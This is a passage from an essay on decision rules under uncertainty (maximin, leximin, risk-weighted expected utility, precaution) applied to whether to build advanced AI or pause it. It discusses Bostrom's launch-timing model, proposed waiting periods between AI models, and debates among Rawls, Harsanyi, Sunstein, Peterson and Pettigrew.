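Build is worth 0, because it is entirely possible that it ends in extinction. Pause reaches 0.6 unless O occurs, so the certainty of reaching 0.6 is 0.7, and pause is worth the smaller of the two numbers, 0.6. The testing plan is also worth 0.6, since it is not at all certain to reach 0.8. The rule therefore ranks pausing above building but testing no higher than pausing. If every state is entirely possible, the rule becomes maximin and all the options tie.

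Fargier and colleagues show that this rule satisfies weak monotonicity, so working backwards through the tree finds a best plan quickly, even though the number of plans grows exponentially with the tree's size. Like maximin, the rule always has a dynamically consistent best plan and may tie that plan with much worse ones.

### Plans as sets of outcomes

The set-based version of leximin, which ignores how many states lead to each outcome, avoids the problem with dividing states but can reverse its ranking even when the list of states is fixed. Resuming if the AI passes has the set {0, 3, 4}, and resuming whatever the result has the set {0, 4}. Adding 1 to every score and a zero to the end of the shorter list gives 1, 4, 5 for the first plan and 1, 5, 0 for the second. The second plan ranks higher because the lists first differ at the second position, where it has 5 and the first plan has 4.

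So at first this rule favours ignoring the test, although the plan that heeds it is better in U and no worse anywhere else. If the outside danger doesn't strike, the sets become {3, 4} and {0, 4}, and the rule then favours heeding the test. Someone following the rule would therefore plan to ignore the result but end up acting on it.

*Sequentially consistent rules of choice under complete uncertainty* (Arlegi, 2007) adapts Sen's principle that an item chosen from a large menu should still be chosen from a smaller one that contains it. Arlegi applies this principle to the outcome that a chooser treats as representative of a set. This kind of consistency has nothing to do with plans over time, although the title seems to promise rules that keep to them.

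An earlier working paper, Arlegi's *Rational Evaluation of Actions Under Complete Uncertainty*, illustrates the idea with someone called Gage, who judges a set by its best outcome if the number of outcomes is odd and by its worst if the number is even. Gage would judge Build's {0, 4, 5} by the 5, but if the 4 dropped out, he would judge {0, 5} by the 0, even though the 5 was still there. Maximin passes Arlegi's test because the worst outcome in a set is still the worst when others drop out. Set-based leximin also starts from the worst outcome, but it still goes wrong in the AI test. The "sequence" in Arlegi's title is the order in which a chooser inspects outcomes within one decision.

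### Sets of probabilities

A cautious chooser with some evidence might use a set of probability assignments and pick the option whose lowest expected value across the set is highest. Economists call this rule maxmin expected utility. It usually violates dynamic consistency, and Ceron and Vergopoulos (2020) show how with an urn example in *Recursive objective and subjective multiple priors*.

The urn holds 100 red, blue, yellow and pink balls, with as many red as yellow and as many blue as pink. The chooser can take a certain 50 cents or a bet that pays $1 if a ball drawn from the urn is blue or yellow. Half the balls must be blue or yellow, so the bet is worth 50 cents on average and the chooser is indifferent. Then they learn whether the ball is one of the red and blue balls or one of the yellow and pink ones. In either case the chance of winning could now be anything from 0 to 1, so the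 bet's lowest expected value is 0 and they prefer the certain 50 cents. If the bet had paid $1.10, they would have preferred it at first and rejected it whichever pair of colors they learned the ball was in.

The conflict disappears if the set of probabilities is "rectangular", meaning that any assumption about the first pair can be combined with any assumption about the second. The chooser then also considers an urn with 50 red balls and 50 pink ones, which contains no winning ball, and so prefers the certain 50 cents from the start. But that urn contradicts the evidence that red and yellow balls are equally numerous. Ceron and Vergopoulos defend adding such cases, despite the evidence, as necessary for being both cautious and consistent.

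A rectangular set also guarantees consistency only for a particular order of news, which the chooser must know in advance. Ceron and Vergopoulos quote the complaint that a theory of learning should not work for one arrangement of information and stop applying when that arrangement changes slightly. People planning an AI pause can hardly specify today everything that a decade of tests might show and when. If they allow every assignment of probabilities, the set is automatically rectangular, but the rule becomes maximin and Build ties with Pause.

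### Bostrom's timing model

Bostrom uses single probabilities instead, in the 2026 model of when to launch superintelligence. The model counts only the interests of people now alive. They have 40 more years to live on average, and Bostrom assumes that a successful launch would cut everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. A failed launch kills everyone at once. If x is the probability of failure, launching now beats never launching when

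(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97 percent. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence raised life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the threshold would be 33 percent.

Few people face a choice between now and never, so Bostrom next asks how long to wait. The probability of failure starts at p and falls as safety work proceeds. Let r be its continuous rate of decline, m the present yearly death rate (1/40) and m′ the rate after success (1/1,400). Each year of waiting makes the launch safer but lets more people die of ordinary causes first. Expected life is greatest after a delay of

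(1/r) × ln[ p(m + r) / (m − m′) ]

or with no delay if this is negative. The formula gives these delays for different starting risks and yearly reductions in risk:

| Starting risk | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **20%** | none | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| **50%** | none | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| **80%** | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

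The longest delays mostly occur when progress is moderate, because slow progress makes waiting pointless unless the risk is very high, and fast progress soon makes further waiting unnecessary. Caring less about the distant future generally lengthens delays, because the centuries of extra life count for less, although the effect can reverse if life after success is much better. Aversion to gambling with one's life also lengthens delays.

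In a more elaborate version, safety work goes fastest just after a system capable of superintelligence exists, because researchers can then study that system directly. The best policy is often to reach that point quickly and then pause for a few months or years. Bostrom's slogan for this is "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

Bostrom also adds tests. The initial risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1 to 99 percent, and a system with a 20 percent risk fails a given test 20 percent of the time. The chooser now launches early after passes and waits after failures, instead of fixing a date in advance. This raises expected value, though Bostrom warns that it works only if decision-makers act on the results.

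Nearly all of this would be irrelevant under leximin. If the only catastrophe is a failed launch, never launching has the better worst outcome, so leximin forbids a launch with a one-in-a-billion risk of failure just as it forbids one with a 97 percent risk. If an outside danger makes the worst outcomes equally bad, leximin's ranking depends on which failures a delay could prevent, but not on how many people would die because of the delay or how likely it is to help.

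| | Safe already | Safe after ten years' work | Never safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Launch now** | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| **Launch in ten years** | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Leximin favours waiting here because waiting leads to extinction in only one state. It would do so even if the middle state had a probability of one in a million, and adding a state in which the work takes fifty years would justify waiting fifty years. In Bostrom's model, by contrast, a starting risk of 5 percent that falls by 10 percent a year justifies no delay.

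An imperfect test creates a similar problem. The testing plan beat Build when U had two parts and the test caught both. If the test catches takeover but might miss misuse, the testing plan's list becomes 0, 0, 3, 4, which loses to Build's 0, 0, 4, 5. Under leximin, a miss counts the same whether it happens once in a thousand tests or nearly every time, so a more reliable test doesn't improve the plan's ranking unless it catches every case of some listed danger.

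On the other hand, Bostrom's answers are only as reliable as their inputs. Someone who has no idea whether safety work cuts the risk by 1 percent a year or by 50 can't choose between launching at once and waiting four years. And for anyone who also cares about future generations, the deaths during a delay matter far less compared with extinction.

### Waiting between models

Some proposals in 2026 are staged plans of roughly this kind. In September, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should slow gains in capability so that risk prevention could keep up. In November, he rejected a general pause as infeasible and undesirable in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), but proposed legal "speed limits" on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems ever faster.

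According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the law would impose a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model could help build the next one. Testers could block a release or further training, and companies could not train or deploy models beyond certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety. Anthropic has begun with a voluntary wait of 14 days, but may still use the model for safety and security work during that time. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) adds that the wait could grow over time. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that the company has also put off training its next model until at least January because of safety and security concerns.

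A wait that ends on schedule whatever researchers find is a mild version of "resume whatever the result". It takes a little time and prevents nothing, so Build dominates it. The wait is worth having only if it comes with the power to block a model. If carrying on without a wait counts as Build, and people stop when they find a fatal fault, we can divide U according to whether two weeks are enough to find the fault.

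| | U, fault found in two weeks | U, fault found later | O | N | Sorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Build** | 0 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 0, 0, 4, 5 |
| **Wait two weeks** | 3 | 0 | 4 | 4.9 | 0, 3, 4, 4.9 |
| **Long pause and test** | 3 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 0, 3, 3, 4 |

Leximin ranks the short wait first. The short wait beats Build because it prevents one extinction, and it beats the long pause at the third position because it ends before the outside danger arrives. But if the chooser divides the later faults into those that take three months to find and those that take years, the short wait has two extinction states and the long pause still has one, so leximin ranks the long pause first.

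Häggström thinks the 14-day wait does far too little. He had earlier compared the situation to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the driver must stop rather than slow down (Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). He optimistically supposes that six more generations of models separate the start of runaway self-improvement from dangerous levels of capability, but six waits of 14 days come to only 84 days. Amodei concedes that 14 days is much shorter than the period he wants in law (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Today's AI safety posts*), but argues that it is enough to stop a new model from improving its successor immediately.

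They disagree mainly about how many serious faults would take longer than two weeks to find, and how likely those faults are. Bostrom's model can at least include such estimates, and its assumption that safety work goes fastest on a newly finished system gives some support to short waits. The model also favours a leading company that uses up its lead on safety, since that kind of pause ends when a rival catches up. Such a pause can't last long, because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to a remark by Amodei that Parekh reports.

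Anyone running such a scheme by leximin would have to fix the list of faults before the waiting period began, and decide then how to treat faults that testers later discover or split. Otherwise each new model could reverse the plan without any evidence that the danger had grown. Anthropic's present steps don't bind it in this way, since Amodei calls them experiments rather than permanent commitments. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed on the same day that limits on how far AI surpasses people should evolve as confidence in safety techniques increases. Confidence comes in degrees, so a chooser who uses only leximin can't tell when there is enough of it to raise the limit.

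## Does a choice made only once justify a worst-case rule?

An insurer can afford to think in averages. If it covers 100,000 houses and about 100 burn down in a year, the premiums on the others pay for the losses. A civilization choosing between Build and Pause has no such pool to draw on. That contrast suggests a case for maximin, leximin and other lexical worst-case rules which doesn't start from axioms. It has three premises:

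- the choice happens once, so there is no series of trials over which losses average out;
- extinction is irreversible, so no later gain can make up for it;
- nobody has well-founded probabilities for either danger.

Someone who accepts all three may conclude that averages are beside the point and that only the bad outcomes should guide the choice.

### One trial or many

The first premise is true of extinction, but expected utility theory does not depend on repetition. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences among gambles meet a few conditions chooses as if maximising expected utility. The conditions all concern gambles taken once, and they include continuity and independence. Independence means that someone who prefers one gamble to another still prefers it when a coin toss decides whether they get the gamble or some third thing.

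The utilities also come from single gambles. Let extinction have a utility of 0 and the best future in the running table a utility of 1. If a chooser thinks ordinary life without advanced AI is exactly as good as a gamble with a 99 percent chance of that best future and a 1 percent chance of extinction, then ordinary life has a utility of 0.99. Someone who thinks a gamble with everyone's lives calls for more caution can set it at 0.9999. The theory therefore allows great caution without giving absolute priority to avoiding extinction. A defender of lexical priority can still reject continuity, but needs a reason other than the number of trials.

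Repeating the choice wouldn't make averages a better guide when the loss is extinction. An insurer can rely on averages because it is still in business after each fire. A civilization that took a 1 percent risk of extinction a hundred times would have about a 37 percent chance of surviving all of them.

The supposedly single choice also consists of many smaller ones. Building involves thousands of decisions about training runs, releases and data centres, and pausing involves inspections, exemptions and renewals. Vredenburgh's point about scope applies here, since a rule may treat the whole series differently from the individual decisions. Suppose people face a thousand small decisions, each with a safe alternative, and each useful option adds a one-in-a-million chance of extinction. Taking the useful option every time adds a total risk of about one in a thousand, which people could weigh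 against the total benefit. Maximin forbids the useful option every time, however large the benefit. But losses short of extinction tend to average out over a thousand decisions, so the first premise covers only part of what is at stake.

### Irreversible losses and missing probabilities

The second premise is also true, but it can't favour either option when both could end in extinction. Irreversibility does support waiting, provided that waiting keeps options open and brings in information. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, cites guidance to US agencies, in effect until 2023, that they might defer a decision until they had more data. The same guidance included a warning that delay has costs. Sunstein notes that an agency without enough data to decide will probably also lack the data to estimate the cost of delay. In state O, delay would lead to extinction.

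In 1921 the economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes each distinguished risks that people can calculate from uncertainties that they can't. Keynes's examples of such uncertainties included the prospect of a European war and the price of copper in twenty years. Economists now speak of Knightian uncertainty when the outcomes are known but their probabilities are not, which decision theorists such as Peterson call ignorance. According to Sunstein, this uncertainty can arise because an event is novel or unrepeatable. So the choice being made only once matters indirectly, because it leaves people with no past cases from which to estimate the odds.

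Milton Friedman and other economists rejected the distinction between risk and uncertainty, arguing that people act as if they assigned a probability to everything. Sunstein replies that an observer could also infer probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strangers, yet the dogs still face real uncertainty. He sees no basis for saying whether the probability that AI will do horrific harm within 50 years is 10, 20, 40 or 60 percent.

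But Sunstein also thinks that complete uncertainty is rare in regulation, because analysts can often say that a risk lies between 1 and 5 percent. Even complete uncertainty doesn't single out a worst-case rule, because maximax, which looks only at the best outcomes, needs no probabilities either. A defender of the worst-case rule still has to explain why the bad outcomes should come first.

### The acceptable minimum

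Rawls gave such an explanation in *A Theory of Justice*, and the first three of Gardiner's conditions for maximin come from it: the probabilities are unknown or very insecure, the chooser cares little for gains above the guaranteed minimum, and the rejected options have unacceptable outcomes. Rawls thought the three conditions worked best in combination, and he called maximin a maxim for special circumstances. None of the conditions concerns how often the choice arises. Under them, maximin is reasonable because it secures a tolerable result and the chooser gives up little to get it.

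In an example from Gardiner, one option brings either $100 or a bullet, and another brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. With no idea of the odds, most people would take the second. If its bad result were also a bullet, the second option would lose its appeal, because it would no longer guarantee survival and would still pay less. Build and Pause are like the options in this changed version, because neither guarantees survival.

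A defender of leximin might answer that it still secures a minimum in every state but one. Build yields at least 4 unless U holds, and Pause yields at least 3 unless O holds. Leximin selects Build, which has the higher minimum.

In the running table, though, Rawls's reasons give this floor little support. Apart from extinction, the worst that Pause can bring is ordinary life without advanced AI, which people could accept. The reasons would fit better if AI could avert the outside danger only through a ruinous war, so that Build scored 1 in O. Leximin would then compare 0, 1, 5 with 0, 3, 3 and select Pause. Unlike the 1, the 3 is tolerable, and many people might care little about rising from 3 to 5.

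Even then, how reassuring a floor is depends on how likely its exception is. A floor of 3 that fails only if a huge asteroid hits is more reassuring than a floor of 4 that has a one-in-five chance of failing. Rawls's chooser could disregard likelihoods because the guaranteed minimum held in every state, but leximin's chooser has no such guarantee. Rawls's rationale therefore partly supports leximin when the options differ in whether they risk a near-catastrophe and the chooser has no reason to think one exception is more likely than the other.

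### Harsanyi's two jobs

The economist John Harsanyi thought maximin unreasonable even before anyone applied it to justice. In the main example of Harsanyi (1975), *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, someone living in New York must choose between a tedious, badly paid job there and an excellent job in Chicago that requires flying out at once.

| | The plane crashes | The plane arrives |
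|---|---|---|
| **New York job** | Poor job, alive | Poor job, alive |
| **Chicago job** | Death | Excellent job, alive |

Maximin selects the New York job, no matter how safe the flight is or how wonderful the Chicago job is. Harsanyi added that, by the same reasoning, nobody could ever cross a street, drive over a bridge or get married.

The example also undermines the one-off argument. Each traveller has only one life, can't get it back, and can't average its loss over other lives. If uniqueness and irreversibility were enough to justify a worst-case rule for civilizations, they would justify one for pedestrians too.

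Harsanyi said that maximin violates continuity, because it can let a single contingency determine the whole choice, no matter how improbable that contingency is. Maskin uses "continuity" for a different condition, which concerns small changes in outcomes and which maximin satisfies.

Leximin selects the New York job as well, since the worst outcomes differ. But that depends on Harsanyi's assumption that staying in New York carries no risk of death. If a crane might fall on the traveller in New York, each job has one fatal state, and leximin selects Chicago because its second-worst outcome is better. This looks sensible, but leximin would switch back to New York if the traveller listed engine failure and bad weather as separate fatal states.

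The simplest reply to Harsanyi from defenders of maximin is that his example doesn't meet Rawls's conditions for using the rule. The traveller can estimate the chance of a crash from airlines' safety records, and cares a great deal about gains above the guaranteed minimum. Harsanyi accepted that maximin sometimes gives reasonable advice, but he thought this happened only when its choice had about as much expected utility as the best option. Nobody can check this claim without probabilities, though Harsanyi sided with the Bayesians, who maximise expected utility even when the objective probabilities are unknown.

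Rawls later separated maximin as a criterion of equity from maximin as a rule for choosing under uncertainty. This distinction protects his theory of justice, but it does not help anyone deciding about AI. He had also warned that counterexamples may show only that a theory is wrong somewhere. Harsanyi answered that counterexamples to a theory's most fundamental principles are a different matter.

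Other economists objected that only an infinitely risk-averse person would follow maximin. Sunstein thinks they are mistaken when nobody knows the odds, because their objection assumes probabilities that the chooser doesn't have. He concedes that the objection is stronger once people can say that a danger is unlikely. Someone who knew that every path to extinction under Build had a probability below one in a billion would be in much the same position as Harsanyi's traveller.

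### Sunstein on maximin and AI

Sunstein neither adopts maximin in general nor rules it out. He wants regulators to ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what they would lose by avoiding it. Suppose one option has a best outcome of 10 and a worst of −5, and another has a best of 15 and a worst of −6. Maximin selects the first. Sunstein would want to know whether the difference between −5 and −6 is trivial or a matter of life and death. Answering that requires at least a rough sense of how far apart the outcomes are, which the ordinal ranking used by leximin does not provide.

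Sunstein would use maximax when the downsides are roughly equal and one upside is immeasurably better. If all extinctions are equally bad, Build and Pause meet that condition for anyone who thinks the 5 is vastly better than the 3, and maximax selects Build. Leximin also selects Build, but because of the 4. In the version where Pause scores 4.5 in U and N, leximin selects Pause, but someone who thinks the 5 is immeasurably better than the 4.5 would follow Sunstein and choose Build.

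Sunstein warns that eliminating the worst cases of AI would also sacrifice "extraordinary gains in terms of money, health, safety and more". Yet he concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable against catastrophes of unknown probability, including those from AI, if it would be imprudent to wait and learn. If people end up taking too many precautions, he writes, "so be it". These positions are compatible as long as excessive precaution sacrifices only money and comfort. But Sunstein also lists new, uncertain risks among the serious problems that eliminating a worst case can create, and in the running table the new risk is extinction.

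Sunstein also shows where rougher methods, such as "breakeven" analysis, stop working. If a technology would cost $500 million and bring benefits worth between $600 million and $500 billion, regulators shouldn't ban it, whatever the probabilities, because even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost. But if costs and benefits could each range from nothing to $900 billion or far more, with human extinction among the possible costs, regulators can't use this method to decide. For the hardest cases, he offers no simple rule and says that someone must exercise judgement.

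He also objects to maximin with the example of a society that faces two kinds of hazard, all expensive to remove. Up to a thousand might each be catastrophic, with unknown probability, and as many others would be extremely bad, with probabilities of up to 90 percent. If the society follows maximin, it spends everything on the possible catastrophes and has nothing left for the disasters that are very likely to happen.

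### When any chance of catastrophe outranks everything else

A problem like that of Sunstein's impoverished society arises in decision theory even when the chooser knows the probabilities. Many people think that no number of mild headaches is as bad as one death. Smith (2025) asks in *How to Model Lexical Priority* what follows if preventing the headaches brings only a chance of a death. Driving to the pharmacy for a friend's painkillers might carry a 1 in 10 million chance of a fatal accident. If avoiding any chance of death takes priority over preventing any number of headaches, the drive is wrong.

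Giving death an infinitely negative value doesn't help. A doctor choosing between medicines with a 20 percent, a 1 percent and a one-in-100-million chance of killing the patient would have to rate all three as equally bad, because any positive fraction of an infinite loss is still infinite. Ranking the options first by expected deaths and then by expected headaches correctly selects the safest medicine, but it still forbids the drive. The lexical utility model ranks catastrophes and ordinary goods in the same way.

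With extinction in place of death, ordinary goods would almost never count. A new hospital uses money and doctors that could have gone to pandemic monitoring, so it probably raises the risk of extinction very slightly. Leximin can similarly rule out the hospital without using probabilities. It does so if the two plans end in extinction in exactly the same states, except for one additional state in which the hospital's budget would have stopped a deadly plague if spent on monitoring.

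The obvious repair is to treat risks below some probability threshold as negligible. Following the philosopher Chad Lee-Stronach, Smith allows, but does not require, the chooser to drop any outcome below the threshold and recalculate with those that remain.

The trouble with this is that the verdict depends on how finely the chooser divides the possibilities, just as it does when leximin compares Build and Pause. Say a pile holds 10 million pills, nearly all of them painkillers, but 10 are poisoned, and the chooser may ignore any outcome less likely than 1 in 5 million. If "handing over a poisoned pill" is a single outcome, its probability is 1 in a million and it counts. If each poisoned pill is a separate outcome, each has a probability of 1 in 10 million and the chooser may ignore all ten.

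Smith tries two ways of deciding how finely to divide outcomes. Merging outcomes that are equally bad settles the original case, but not one in which the first poisoned pill would kill one person, the second two, and so on. These outcomes differ in value, so they stay separate and the chooser may ignore them, although more lives are at stake. Dividing outcomes as finely as possible is worse, because each of the 10 million pills, including the harmless ones, then has a probability below the threshold, and no outcomes are left to calculate with. Lee-Stronach would instead compare each outcome's probability with that of the likeliest outcome. Some outcome then always remains, but dividing the outcomes further can still change the answer.

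Smith's own solution is to define negligible risks by abnormality. An outcome is abnormal to the extent that it would need a special explanation. A fatal crash on a short drive, with a sober driver and a sound car, would need one, such as failed brakes or someone running into the road. Picking a poisoned pill at random from a pile that contains some would not, and neither would picking any particular pill. Abnormality also differs from probability when the chooser divides an outcome. "A or B" is as abnormal as the less abnormal of the two, so at least one part is always as normal as the whole. Smith proves that dividing outcomes further can change verdicts, but only up to a point.

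Stability has drawbacks. The risk from a single poisoned pill among a billion is never negligible, so nobody may give someone a pill from that pile to cure a headache. An outcome can also be both probable and abnormal, in which case the chooser might be entitled to ignore a likely death. Smith finds this troubling and leaves it for later work.

The threshold would largely decide between Build and Pause. If an outside danger that only AI could stop is too abnormal to count but uncontrollable AI is not, Pause carries no catastrophic risk that counts, and it wins. If both are too abnormal to count, ordinary costs and benefits decide. If both count, the option with the lower probability of extinction wins, and ordinary goods again make no difference. People are unlikely to agree on which case applies. Someone who expects training to produce systems with unintended aims would think a takeover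 needed no special explanation, while someone who regards AI as ordinary engineering would think it did.

### Peterson and Boyer-Kassem on incoherence

Peterson's objection to precaution is more severe than the complaint that it ignores ordinary goods. He argued that his two theorems of 2006 show the precautionary principle to be incoherent as a rule for choosing between options. The more general of the two derives a contradiction from four conditions:

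- precaution: if one option is sufficiently more likely than another to have a fatal outcome, the chooser prefers the other, provided the two fatal outcomes are equally bad and neither is negligibly unlikely;
- the Archimedean condition: if a good outcome becomes likelier at the expense of a better one, some reduction in the likelihood of a fatal outcome exactly makes up for it;
- dominance: the chooser never prefers an option that is at least as bad in every state;
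- total order: the chooser's preferences are complete, asymmetric and transitive.

A gamble with equal chances of +10, +5, −5 and −10 illustrates the second condition. Moving ten percentage points of probability from +10 to +5 makes the gamble worse, and moving ten points from −10 to −5 might exactly restore its value.

In *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, Boyer-Kassem (2017) accepts the logic of Peterson's argument but disputes its premises. One objection is that Peterson's framework needs a complete list of outcomes, while many people want precaution most when the list has gaps. For instance, nobody foresaw that refrigerants would damage the ozone layer. The second objection is that the Archimedean condition conflicts with precaution unsurprisingly, because it rules out the belief that some outcomes are too bad for ordinary benefits to make up for.

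The third objection is that Peterson's statement of precaution compares only the most likely fatal outcome of each option. Boyer-Kassem imagines a leaking nuclear plant and two ways to repair it.

| | S1 (40%) | S2 (20%) | S3 to S6 (10% each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First repair** | Leak fixed | Leak fixed | Team dies |
| **Second repair** | Leak fixed | Team dies | Leak fixed |

The first repair has a 40 percent chance of killing the team and the second has a 20 percent chance, so a cautious manager would choose the second. But Peterson's condition selects the first, because no single fatal state for the first repair has a probability above 10 percent, while the most likely one for the second has a probability of 20 percent. If the manager merges the last four states into one, the condition selects the second repair.

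Peterson defended the theorem in *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2017). In *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent* (2017), Boyer-Kassem quotes him as replying that the theorem assumes nothing about what the decision-maker knows, only that likelihoods and outcomes have some order, which further information might reveal. Peterson also thought the table with merged states described the plant better. Boyer-Kassem objects that Peterson gave no reason for this, and that the four states need not be identical, since a different device might explode in each.

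Peterson conceded that the key intuition behind the Archimedean condition is "at odds with the precautionary ...". The theorem therefore proves that nobody can combine precaution with a willingness to make every trade-off, but a person who rejects such trade-offs isn't contradicting themselves. Boyer-Kassem says the dispute concerns how people value different kinds of outcome, which seems right.

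Leximin also avoids the contradiction. It satisfies dominance and total order, but it doesn't use likelihoods, so it doesn't rely on Peterson's other two conditions. But it shares the weakness Boyer-Kassem found in Peterson's version of precaution, because it selects the second repair when there are six states but ranks the two repairs equally if the manager merges the last four states.

### Giving bad outcomes extra weight

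A chooser can be cautious without making any outcome lexically prior. Under Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility, people still combine utilities and probabilities, but they may give worse outcomes more weight than the probabilities alone would justify.

In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) explains the theory with a birdwatcher, Sheila, who enjoys every new species equally. She is sure to see 49 new species at one reserve and has an even chance of seeing 100 or none at another. The second reserve has the higher expected value, 50, but it seems reasonable for her to choose the first.

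For three outcomes, from the worst, u1, to the best, u3, the risk-weighted value is

u1 + R(p2) × (u2 − u1) + R(p3) × (u3 − u2)

Here p2 is the probability of getting at least u2, and p3 is the probability of getting u3. The function R represents the chooser's attitude to risk. If R(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. If R(p) = p^k with k above 1, the chance of doing better counts for less than its probability, and the chooser is risk-averse. With k = 1.5, Sheila would accept 35 species for certain instead of the gamble.

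We can apply the formula to Build and Pause by treating the scores as amounts and assigning a probability of 0.2 to U, 0.01 to O and 0.79 to N.

| k | Build | Pause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.99 | 2.97 |
| 1.5 | 3.56 | 2.96 |
| 2 | 3.18 | 2.94 |
| 3 | 2.54 | 2.91 |

The choice switches from Build to Pause when k is about 2.4, so moderate caution is possible, which Maskin's axioms for leximin ruled out. As k rises further, the choice depends increasingly on which option makes extinction less likely. An extremely risk-averse chooser therefore picks Pause here, while leximin, though pessimistic, picks Build.

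Pettigrew finds that caution does not always favour survival. He considers four possible futures and a donor who wants to do the most good, measured by total human happiness minus suffering.

| Future | Value | Probability if the donor does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10^19 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10^11 | Nearly 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10^4 | 1% |
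| Long and miserable | −10^19 | 1 in 10 million |

One charity would lower the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000, and another would raise it by the same amount through a peaceful, painless end to humanity. In both cases, the other three outcomes keep their relative probabilities. Ordinary expected utility favours the first charity by a wide margin. But with k = 1.5, the second charity ranks best, followed by doing nothing and then the first charity.

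This is because the table includes an outcome worse than extinction, a long miserable future. That future is a hundredth as likely as the long happy one, but at this level of risk aversion it gets nearly five times as much weight (about 1.5 in 10 million against 0.3 in 10 million). Anything that keeps humanity going makes both futures more likely, and the extra misery outweighs the extra happiness.

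The result holds under large changes in the probability of extinction, but it is more sensitive to how good the long happy future would be. If art, science and other achievements made that future more than about two and a half times as good, a donor with k = 1.5 would go back to preventing extinction. With k = 1.6, the future would have to be more than eight times as good. Pettigrew also argues that even people who aren't risk-averse may have to follow the cautious verdict when they choose for others. For example, if some members of a roped climbing party would rather turn back than risk serious injury, the leader should turn back even if most want to go on.

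Pettigrew doesn't recommend acting on any of this. He expects many readers to treat the conclusion as a reason to reject the assumptions about value, and he is undecided himself.

The problem is worse for maximin and leximin. Neither charity rules out the long miserable future, but an option that made extinction certain would. Under either rule, that option would rank above every option that left the miserable future possible, however improbable that future was and however much happiness was at stake. Someone who wants a worst-case rule to protect humanity therefore has to deny that any future with survivors could be worse than extinction, or exclude such futures as not credible.

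### Leximin as a last resort

A more modest proposal is to use leximin only when expected values don't decide between the two options. The chooser starts with whatever evidence there is, even if it supports only a range of probabilities. If one option has the higher expected value throughout that range, the chooser picks it, and otherwise uses leximin.

This handles Harsanyi's traveller, who has good evidence about planes, and Sunstein's society, which knows that some of its hazards are 90 percent likely. It also fits Rawls's first condition. Leximin would apply to Build and Pause only if the evidence left their ranking open, and even then its answer would change if someone divided U in two.

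Using leximin as a backup creates its own problem once there are three options. Suppose there are two states, and the evidence puts the probability of the first between 10 and 50 percent.

| | First state | Second state | Expected value at 10% | Expected value at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | 10 | 9 | 5 |
| **B** | 12 | 0.5 | 1.65 | 6.25 |
| **C** | 1 | 2 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

A has a higher expected value than C throughout the range, so A beats C. Expected values don't settle the other two comparisons, so the chooser applies leximin to them. C beats B because C's worst outcome is 1 and B's is 0.5, and B beats A because A's worst outcome is 0. The chooser's preferences therefore form a cycle.

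Applying each test in turn to the whole menu, as Manzini and Mariotti do, avoids the cycle but makes the ranking depend on which options are available. With A on the menu, expected value eliminates C and leximin then selects B, but without A the chooser would pick C over B. Neither problem can arise when Build and Pause are the only options. But a government could also cap AI development, pause and test, or wait two weeks between models, and adding one of these options might change how it ranks the others.
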